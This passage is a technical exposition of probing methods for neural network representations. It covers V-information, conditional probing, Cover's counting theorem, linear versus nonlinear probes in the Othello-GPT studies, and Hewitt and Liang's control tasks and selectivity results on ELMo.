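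A linear rule can still get XOR right on three of the four pairs. With u = 1, v = −1 and c = −1, the score is 1 for (1, −1), −1 for both "no" pairs, and −3 for (−1, 1). Answering "yes" whenever the score is positive therefore misclassifies only (−1, 1), giving 75% accuracy. The loss is 0.45 bits on each correctly classified pair and 4.40 bits on the wrong one. The average is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from giving each answer a probability of one half. Dividing u, v and c by 100 keeps the accuracy at 75% and lowers the average loss to just above 1 bit, but the loss can never go below 1 bit. A researcher would therefore find XOR well above chance when measuring accuracy, but not when measuring loss in bits.

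The two measures disagree because the pair that the rule gets wrong lies furthest from the boundary, where the probe is most confident. Suppose the reader may instead draw a linear boundary and attach any probability to each side. The best choice is to give "yes" a probability of one on the side holding only (1, −1) and one third on the other. That leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty, so this reader gets 0.31 bits. Calling V "linear" therefore does not fully specify it.

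Now let a layer map (a, b) to (a, b, ab), which is injective and so leaves the mutual information at 1 bit. Because ab is −1 exactly when a and b differ, a logistic probe with the score −5ab is right every time with a loss of only 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. The V-information has gone from 0 to 1 bit. The layer added nothing that a reader able to multiply two numbers did not already have, only accessibility to readers who can't. (Whether language models carry such products in their activations is an empirical question.)

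*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the same point about comparing networks. Two representations that differ for a rigid reader may be equivalent for a more flexible one, so whether two networks represent something in the same way also depends on V.

### Estimating it from samples

Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions. According to Xu and colleagues, one popular estimator can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128 examples, even when the true value is larger. The variance of another estimator grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

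Restricting V makes the problem easier. Suppose that no predictor's log-probability is ever larger than B in size. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information measured on N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit noise on N examples. For typical families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the other term does. Simple families fit noise less well, so the guarantee is better for them, and it is not useful for an unrestricted family.

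The bound is loose in practice. Xu and colleagues work it out for linear regression with vectors, targets and weights of limited length. If all those limits are 1, the possible error at 95% confidence is about 35/√N in natural-log units, where N is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the error could be as large as 0.35, while the V-information in this set-up cannot exceed 0.5. Reducing the possible error to 0.035 takes a million examples. Probing papers instead rely on held-out data, which gives a much tighter check on the loss of one particular probe. The theorem does establish that the estimate converges, at a rate that in the linear case does not depend on the number of dimensions.

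### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as the embedding layer, which holds a vector for each word before the network mixes in context. They usually train a probe on each and subtract the baseline probe's score from the layer probe's. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing, and they showed that it can hide what a layer contributes.

In the earlier example, one word in ten is ambiguous, like "walk", but always clear in context. If nouns and verbs are equally common overall, a linear probe on the embeddings could get 0.9 of the label's 1 bit. Suppose a layer has a single entry, which is 1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for an ambiguous word used as a verb, and 0 for every other word. A probe on this layer alone gets only 0.1 bits, so baselined probing gives the layer a score of −0.8, even though it contains all the information about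 the label that the embeddings lack.

Conditional probing gives the second probe both vectors, joined end to end. If B is the baseline and R the layer, the score is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example this is 0.1 bits, the amount of uncertainty that the layer removes. For an unlimited reader, the two methods agree whenever the baseline can be computed from the layer, because adding the baseline then gives the reader no new information. Pimentel and colleagues' gain relied on this. Hewitt and colleagues note that with real probes, Pimentel and colleagues' procedure amounts to baselined probing. A difference between two amounts of usable information can legitimately be negative.

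Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with an embedding layer and twelve more layers. They used linear probes with a softmax, and most of the data came from OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of English text. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remained about two kinds of label for four of the twelve layers. With the embeddings alone, 0.336 bits remained for part of speech and 1.468 for dependency labels.

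| Layer | Part of speech: layer alone | Part of speech: with embedding | Dependency label: layer alone | Dependency label: with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 |

When each layer is probed alone, layer 12 is the worst of the twelve for part of speech, and part-of-speech information appears to peak at layer 4 and then decay. When the embedding is added, layer 12 does better than layer 1, and layers 3 to 11 are within 0.003 bits of one another. The rise in uncertainty from the best layer to the last falls from 0.044 bits to 0.008. Most of what the deeper layers seemed to lose was easy access to the word itself, and the information they had gained from context stayed accessible.

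The other variables changed less. For dependency labels, the rise from the best layer to the last shrank by about a quarter. For sentence sentiment and named entities, such as people and places, the trend across layers was essentially the same with either method. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embeddings, the first layer's lead over the second for part of speech halved from 0.04 bits to 0.02. None of these reversals is large in practice. RoBERTa's last layer labels 96.9% of words correctly by itself and 97.5% with the embedding, compared with 97.6% and 97.7% for the best layers.

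The figures for layer 12 also show how far a linear probe is from an ideal observer. If the layer's vector determines the word, as the work on injectivity suggests it nearly always does, an ideal observer would gain nothing from also receiving the embedding, but the linear probe gained 0.045 bits.

A conditional score can also mislead because it counts information that helps only in combination with the baseline. Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1, n is unrelated noise that is also 1 or −1, and the baseline holds only their sum. The sum determines Y when it is 2 or −2, which happens half the time, so the baseline provides 0.5 bits about Y. A layer that holds only n provides none by itself. But a linear probe with access to both can subtract n from the sum to recover Y, so the layer gets a conditional score of 0.5 bits even though it is unrelated to Y. The conditional score measures what a reader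 who already has the baseline would gain from the layer, which may differ from what the layer holds about the variable.

Later work has kept the method and varied the baseline. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting from text and past measurements, computes the conditional score as the difference between R-squared with the text and R-squared without it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) replaces the embedding layer as the baseline with whatever information the scientific question calls for, and adds a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input supports. An R-squared of 0.6 is only slightly better than a baseline of 0.58, but it is far above a baseline of 0.1 and close to a ceiling of 0.65.

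### Limits on finding the predictor

V-information limits what a reader may compute for each example but allows unlimited effort in choosing the predictor. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider this a weakness. If V contains all fast programs, for instance, one of them has the secret key to the encrypted messages written into it and decrypts them all. The infimum covers that program even if nobody could ever find it, so the encrypted text would be fully usable by this definition.

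Linear probes mostly avoid the problem because fitting them is a convex optimization, so a computer can find the best weights quickly. There may still be too few labelled examples. V-information does not depend on how many the reader has, and Pimentel and Cotterell designed their Bayesian measure to account for this.

Finzi and colleagues limit the total time for training and prediction. They look for the program within this limit that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. They call this program's length epiplexity, a measure of the structure in the data that an observer with that much time can learn. The bits needed to encode the data are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to such an observer.

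They demonstrated the split with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update in steps based on their own states and their neighbours'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and needed to learn little structure. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the outcome was effectively random for them. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the models learned a lot of structure. The starting row fully determines the outcome under all three rules, so an ideal observer would have no uncertainty about the outcome in any of the three cases.

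These experiments measure datasets rather than a network's representations, so they don't replace probing. But they show that a gap between ideal and limited observers also occurs outside linear probing. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) found a similar gap in quantum information theory, where a limited observer may be unable to compress a state that has almost no entropy for an unlimited one.

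### Naming the reader

An obvious objection to V-information is that it depends on which reader the researcher chooses. The pair (a, b) has no usable information about XOR for a logistic probe, 0.31 bits for a reader that can set a threshold and calibrate each side, and 1 bit for a reader that can multiply. The question "Does this layer encode XOR?" then has no answer until someone specifies the reader, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can look for a reader that gives it.

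Claims that a representation does not encode something also depend on the reader. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three standard datasets, the attribute was mostly hidden from that family, but other families could usually extract more information about it.

The defence of measuring information relative to a reader is that mutual information also assumes one, an observer with unlimited computation. For that observer, every lossless layer contains the same information about the variable. Xu and colleagues describe V-information as explicit about its assumptions, "as a feature instead of a bug". Once a researcher has fixed the family of predictors, the variable and the data, V-information has a definite value, so others can check the researcher's estimate by making their own.

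Hewitt and colleagues treat V, the set of functions a probe may use, as a hypothesis about the form in which a network holds a variable. One well-known proposal was that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree equals the squared distance between their vectors after a linear map. Others later argued that curved, hyperbolic space fits better. Researchers can compare these rival choices of V on held-out sentences, but not by mutual information, which does not depend on V.

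A difference between readers can itself be a finding. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They fine-tuned language models to predict from a listing's text whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information about this decision rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information that people could use. Frey and Ethayarajh caution that with models this large, nobody can be sure that training found the best predictor in the family. Some work on network internals now specifies the reader too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents its scores as relative to the decoder, not as estimates of Shannon information.

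This defence supports the claim that a specified reader can extract the variable, but it doesn't show that the reader resembles anything inside the network. *Representation in large language models* discusses several conditions for representation, including that the system itself must be able to exploit the information. Under that condition, the relevant reader is the rest of the network. A linear probe is a plausible stand-in because later layers begin by applying linear maps to the same vector, but those layers then perform nonlinear operations that the probe can't. The probe may therefore miss variables that the network can use, or find ones that it doesn't use. The theory doesn't help in choosing a better reader, since Hewitt and colleagues hold that the reasons for choosing V must come from outside the theory, and they deliberately avoid saying which family is correct.

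## How simple a probe should be

Under the theory of usable information, the researcher chooses the probe. Some researchers want the strongest probe they can train, because a weak one misses information. Others want a simple one, usually linear, because a strong probe can compute the answer itself.

### The argument for strong probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* derives its preference for strong probes from the lower bound on mutual information. Let p(t | r) be the true probability of label t given representation r, and let q(t | r) be the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's loss on an example splits into two terms:

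−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

Now average over all examples. The left side becomes the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R). The first term on the right becomes H(T | R), the ideal observer's remaining uncertainty, and the second becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The divergence can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, putting x = q/p and averaging with weights p gives, in natural-log units,

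−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the probe's loss is never below H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The gap between the two sides equals the average divergence. In the earlier example, the ideal observer is always 90% sure which of two equally common labels is right, so the representation carries 0.53 bits. An underconfident probe that always gives the likelier label 70% has a loss of 0.64 bits, which establishes only 0.36 bits of information. An overconfident probe that gives that label 99% establishes 0.32 bits, and one that gives it 85% establishes 0.52. All three probes are 90% accurate. No probe can establish more than 0.53 bits, so the highest figure is always the closest to the true value.

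The inequality holds for the average loss on new examples, not for the loss on the probe's own training examples.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked in 2019 whether a high probe score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing* calls this a false dichotomy and argues that a probe cannot be too powerful. On this view, a probe can learn to predict new labels from the representation only if the representation carries information about them.

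### The argument for simple probes

A probe that is a large enough neural network, trained on enough games, could learn the rules of a board game and compute the position of every piece from a list of the moves. Its success would show only that the moves determine the board, which was already known. The same probe could do just as well on the activations of a second network that preserves the moves it received as input, even if that network never computed the board. A probe too simple to apply the rules can succeed only if the second network has already done most of that computation.

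Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pareto Probing* that looking for the most accurate probe amounts to ordinary research on building good taggers and parsers. That research is useful, but it is about language rather than the network.

The two sides are estimating different quantities. A strong probe estimates I(T; R), and a linear one estimates the V-information for linear readers. The difference shows up in how each side accounts for the probe's excess loss:

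H_q(T | R) − H(T | R) = [H_V(T | R) − H(T | R)] + [H_q(T | R) − H_V(T | R)]

The first bracket is the information that even the best probe in the family cannot extract, and the second is the additional information that the trained probe misses. Both are error when estimating mutual information, but only the second is error when estimating usable information, which is defined relative to the probe family. In the XOR example, a logistic probe gives an estimate of zero bits, which is one bit too low for mutual information but exactly right for linearly usable information. Using a deep network instead would change the quantity being estimated without improving the estimate of linearly usable information.

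*Information-Theoretic Probing* accepts that simple probes may reveal how information is structured and whether later parts of a system could easily use it. But it warns against measuring a probe's simplicity by counting its layers, because a neural network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

### Reasons for choosing a linear probe

A simple probe does not have to be linear. Alain and Bengio argued that a deep classifier's task is to produce a representation that its final, linear layer can use. This justifies a linear probe at the final layer, but *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* recounts other researchers' objection that earlier layers need not hold information linearly. *Pareto Probing* cites a finding that a word's position in the sentence often lies on a spiral in BERT's activations.

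One reason to use a linear probe at any layer of a transformer is that the next layer begins by rescaling the activations and multiplying them by weight matrices, and one row of such a matrix could read whatever the probe can. But the nonlinear steps that follow can read more. In the XOR example, one hidden unit can compute max(0, a − b) and another max(0, b − a). Their sum is 2 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, so one ordinary layer can read a variable on which every logistic probe scores zero. Attention heads can also read more than a linear probe, because they multiply activations from two positions together.

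Linear probes nonetheless often succeed, and Zhang and McCoy (2026) offer an explanation in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They hypothesize that networks bind each content element, or filler, to its place in a structure, or role. In "the actor will see the chef", the filler "actor" has the role of subject. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r, and binding multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r to give a grid of numbers. The representation is a linear transformation of the sum of these grids.

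Multiplying the sum by a vector u recovers a role's filler if u's dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For example, if the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1), then u = (1, −1) has dot products of 1 and 0 with them, so multiplying by u removes the object's filler and leaves the subject's. Such a u exists for each role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. Because this operation is linear, a linear probe can perform it.

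Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to the activations of six models on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90% of the variance in three models built to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in three language models. Linear probes they built from the fit, without further training, performed about as well as trained ones. But all the sentences had the same simple form, and the fit may leave up to 40% of the variance in the language models unexplained, so the activations could still encode many variables that a linear probe would miss.

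Alain and Bengio's more practical reason was convexity, which rules out a bad training run as the cause of a poor score. But this is a fact about the researcher's convenience, and a network has no reason to arrange its variables so that probes are easy to fit. Nor does convexity single out linear probes. A probe that receives all the pairwise products of the activations as extra inputs is also convex to fit, and it solves XOR. (With 4,096 activations, it would have about 8.4 million extra inputs.)

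Finally, a linear probe yields a direction that researchers can examine. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that a transformer's running vector is the sum of what each earlier component has added. A linear score w·h therefore splits into separate contributions:

w·(h₁ + h₂ + …) = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + …

A researcher can trace a linear probe's score back to particular components of the network, but the score of a probe with a hidden layer does not split up this way. In a network trained on the board game Othello, Nanda and colleagues compared the probe's direction for "this square is empty" with what attention heads in the first layer write when someone has played on the square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.86 over 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The probe was mostly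 detecting that nobody had played on the square, which the heads copy from the list of moves.

A direction can be easy to examine and still have almost no influence on the network's output, like those that Emneby and colleagues found.

### Cover's counting theorem

In thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can learn a lot by itself, although people who prefer linear probes often assume it is too weak to do so. The standard result is Thomas Cover's counting theorem, which people usually cite from a 1965 paper. Cover had already stated and proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he credited earlier versions to several others.

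There are 2^N ways to give each of N points in d dimensions one of two labels. Let C(N, d) be the number of these labellings for which a flat boundary through the origin can separate the points with one label from the points with the other. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add a new point to the N old ones, and consider any separable labelling of the old points. If one of its separating boundaries passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence

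C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule gives

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

In a plane, where d is 2, the formula gives 2N labellings. A line through the origin can produce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

The fraction of labellings that are separable, C(N, d)/2^N, equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. When N is at most d, getting fewer than d heads is certain, so every labelling is separable. When N is 2d, fewer than d heads in 2d − 1 tosses is as likely as d or more, so half of all labellings are separable.

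With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of 4,096 examples and half of all labellings of 8,192. (A bias term adds one dimension, which raises these figures to 4,097 and 8,194.) The share it can fit drops sharply around the halfway point, from all but about five in a million labellings of 7,800 examples to only about five in a million of 8,600. A nonlinear probe can easily have fewer weights than this linear one, since a neural network with 50 inputs and ten hidden units has only about 500.

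When examples are scarce, perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a relation between the vectors and the labels, because the theorem implies that the probe would almost certainly have fitted coin flips just as well. Held-out accuracy can still provide such evidence. If a coin flip decides each label independently, the test labels are unrelated to the training data, so any probe, however large, will be right half the time on average. With 1,000 test words, its score would fall outside 47–53% only about one time in twenty. A held-out score of 90% must therefore reflect some real relation between the vectors and the labels.

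The labels have to be independent across examples, though. If every occurrence of "walk" gets the same random label, a probe that memorises that label in training will also get "walk" right in the test. Control tasks assign labels this way.

Capacity also affects how many labelled examples a probe needs. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that separate the training points would put it in one class and others would put it in the other. For a separable labelling chosen at random in many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the number of training examples, N, reaches about twice the number of dimensions, d. After that, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is close to 1/(N/d − 1), which is a third at N = 4d and a ninth at N = 10d. With 4,096 activations, about a third of new points would still be ambiguous after 16,384 labelled examples. In practice,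 it helps that examples of the same class tend to bunch together and that training tends to put the boundary midway between classes, both of which Cover left out.

Real activations may also give a linear probe less freedom than the theorem suggests. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. In their extension of the theorem, the halfway point is twice the number of dimensions that the data span. If the data form several pieces, the piece that spans the fewest dimensions sets the limit. If vectors with 4,096 entries all lay in a 300-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be 600 examples rather than 8,192. Activations that vary even slightly in every direction span the full space, but separating them along directions with little variation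 takes very large weights, so the size of a probe's weights matters as well as their number.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* proposes that researchers report a probe's accuracy and complexity together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both more accurate and simpler. Plotting the optimal probes for a representation gives a frontier, and the area under it (the Pareto hypervolume) summarises the trade-off in one number.

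Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank and the nuclear norm of the weight matrix W. The rank is the number of independent directions the probe reads. The nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, also grows with the size of the weights. For neural-network probes, they measured how accurately each kind of probe could fit shuffled labels in training. This is an experimental counterpart to Cover's calculation.

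They then showed that if the probe has to be as simple as possible, the best representation is a one-hot vector, which is absurd because a one-hot vector only identifies the word. Even at higher levels of complexity, measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot or fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT's in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This is partly because context can add little on this task. A dictionary that looks up each word's label in the training data already gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

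The comparison may also have favored the one-hot vectors. Pimentel and colleagues trained the vectors for one-hot words along with the probe but kept the other representations fixed. Their penalty applied only to W, so anything those vectors learned would not have counted as complexity.

On a harder task, finding the full tree of grammatical links in a sentence, BERT did much better than fastText in English, with a hypervolume of 0.57 compared with 0.40. It also did better in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly worse in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

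The frontier still depends on the choice of complexity measure, which Pimentel and colleagues call a very open problem. For example, the nuclear norm depends on the units of the activations. If someone multiplies every activation by ten, a weight matrix W with a tenth of the norm makes the same predictions, so the representation looks easier to read. A frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity and protects against picking whichever single probe suits the researcher's conclusion, but it can't determine how much complexity is acceptable.

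### Matching the probe to a component

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes a rule to replace the researcher's choice of probe. Under this rule, a probe should have the same architecture as the component whose access to the variable is in question. A final layer that consists of a linear map and a softmax therefore calls for a linear probe, while an attention head calls for a probe with a different architecture.

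An attention head scores a pair of words i and j as (K rᵢ)·(Q rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the words' representations and K and Q are weight matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The attentional probe uses the same formula with newly trained K and Q. The probability of a syntax tree is the product of the weights of all its links, divided by the sum of such products over every possible tree. This probe is far more restricted than a deep network, but it is not linear, because the score multiplies two representations together.

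The paper estimates that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A more restricted version with K equal to Q, modelled on earlier syntax probes, extracted only 23 bits from the best English model, so the earlier design missed about 5 bits that an attention head could have extracted. An untrained transformer did not give comparable results. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a strong neural network's loss, so it is probably too low, and BERT's 90% share of that total is probably somewhat too high.

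This principle answers the objection that linear probes are unlike the layers that read the activations, and it justifies its choice of probe better than the other proposals here. But a real head's K and Q come from training on the network's own task. When the researchers put the weights from BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head produced anything close to syntax trees, though several heads together might still use parts of the trees. The probe therefore measures what a head could extract if it had been trained to do so. It also tests only one component at a time, and the next two layers may be able to extract a variable that a single head cannot.

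### The Othello board

Both sides of the dispute can cite strong quantitative results from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither the rules nor any picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

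They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate as low as 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

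Nanda and colleagues used the same network but relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. The table shows the percentage of squares their probes classified correctly at four of the eight layers, which are numbered from zero.

| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
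| One hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The arithmetic behind the change is XOR again. Let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then m = s × c, so c = s × m. If the activations hold s and m along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but can't multiply them to get c, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. So if Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, where "black" and "mine" are the same label, their linear probes should have succeeded.

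The linear probes' 75% accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks colours in black-and-white terms. *How High Is 0.6?* found that predicting the board from who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, gives 80% accuracy, which is higher than the linear probes' score. With discs labelled as mine and yours, the same baseline reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, so the probe was detecting the effect of the flips.

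In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains the relative coding by noting that the network predicts moves for both players. Coding pieces as "mine" and "yours" lets the same rule for legal moves work on every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the relative board succeeds even when the network has only one layer.

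The strong probe found information that affected the network's predictions. Li and colleagues used the probe's gradients to edit the activations so that one disc changed colour, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors after such edits, compared with 2.72 without them. The simpler edit of adding a "mine" or "yours" direction lowered the average to 0.10. However, the strong probe could not show what form the variable took, because it would have scored well with either set of labels.

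The linear result is also open to the objection that the researchers moved a nonlinear step from the probe into the labels. Relabelling the board as "mine" and "yours" multiplies c by s, which the probe's hidden layer had been doing. The step is harmless here because it is one rule for all 64 squares, has no fitted weights, and has an obvious reason in how the game works. A relabelling picked from thousands because it gave the best linear score would deserve as much suspicion as a very large probe.

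## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well on new sentences by memorising the usual label of each word. If it has learned to label "dog" a noun, it will nearly always be right about that word, even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise word labels by giving it a second task that it can only do by memorising.

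Hewitt's blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, to illustrate the problem. Suppose a network's vectors separate Q from the other two but treat R and S alike. If the vectors also reveal which word they belong to, a probe can learn from its labelled examples which words are R and which are S. Its high score will then suggest that the network distinguishes all three.

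### Building a control task

A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels of the real task but replaces the labels themselves.

1. List every word in the vocabulary.
2. Draw a label for each word at random. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew from the 45 tags in proportion to how often each occurs in real text.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
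4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The label of "dog" doesn't help predict the label of "cat", and the network can't have learned the labels because they were drawn after its training ended. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and then output the label it memorized for that word.

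In a control task small enough to solve by hand, a language has four words, each used equally often as a noun and as a verb. A network represents each occurrence as a vector with two entries. The first is 1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, and the second is a number that identifies the word. A coin flip for each word determines its control label.

| Word | Vector as a noun | Vector as a verb | Control label |
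|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | noun |
| run | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | noun |
| drink | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | verb |
| play | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) | noun |

On the real task, a linear probe reads the first entry and is always right. On the control task, it would have to separate "drink" from the words on both sides of it, which a linear probe can't do. It can get at most three of the four words right, for example by calling everything a noun, so its selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points. A probe with a hidden layer can respond only to values near 3, so it scores 100% on both tasks and has a selectivity of zero. Both probes use the same vectors and have the same accuracy on the real task, so their selectivity differs only because one memorises better than the other.

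Even a probe that has memorised every word's label in its training data can only guess the labels of words it hasn't seen. If 95% of the words in the test text also occur in the training text, and the probe guesses 10% of the rest correctly, its control accuracy can't exceed 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for the harder task of finding each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed label per word would not work for sentences of different lengths. They instead randomly assigned each word to attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

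### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang took their vectors from the first of the two context-dependent layers of ELMo, a model trained on 5.5 billion words. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, an annotated collection of English text with 39,832 training sentences. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For heads, the simplest probe was bilinear, which means it scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a weight matrix and then by the other word's vector.

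The table gives the default probes' accuracies in per cent, then the selectivity of two variants. One variant used dropout, which sets a random share (here 40%) of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Hewitt and Liang chose the other variant's settings by hand, using the control task.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | With dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
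| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Head | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Head | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's running text gives 16.7 and 1.3 as the selectivities of the bilinear and two-hidden-layer probes without regularisation. Its own table shows that these are the figures with dropout.)

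Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's greater power and is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised the random labels of most words, which fits Cover's result that linear classifiers have a large capacity in high dimensions.

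For heads, the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about syntax in ELMo, and they accepted that a researcher might prefer the less selective probe here. The selectivities of the two tasks are not on a common scale, because memorising one of three rules differs from memorising one of 45 tags. Selectivities of 26.0 for parts of speech and 6.6 for heads therefore don't show that ELMo represents parts of speech more plainly.

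### Making probes more selective

Researchers usually regularise a probe to narrow the gap between its training and test accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that this does not reliably stop it from memorising words. Dropout at 40% slightly raised the control accuracy of both part-of-speech networks, from 92.8% to 93.4% and from 93.2% to 94.1%. This is probably because a control label holds for every occurrence of a word, so a probe that generalises better from one occurrence to another also does better on the control task. Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes. The bilinear probe was far more selective with dropout than with the settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand, although they wrote that their choices beat dropout in all cases.

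Shrinking the probe worked better. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer probe still labelled 97.2% of words correctly, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.2 points and its control accuracy by 7.2 points. Probes with hundreds of hidden units were evidently much larger than the part-of-speech task required.

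Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary labels. For heads, it lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks at the right strength, but Hewitt and Liang had to search for that strength. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech and helped somewhat for heads.

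### Why the less accurate layer was more selective

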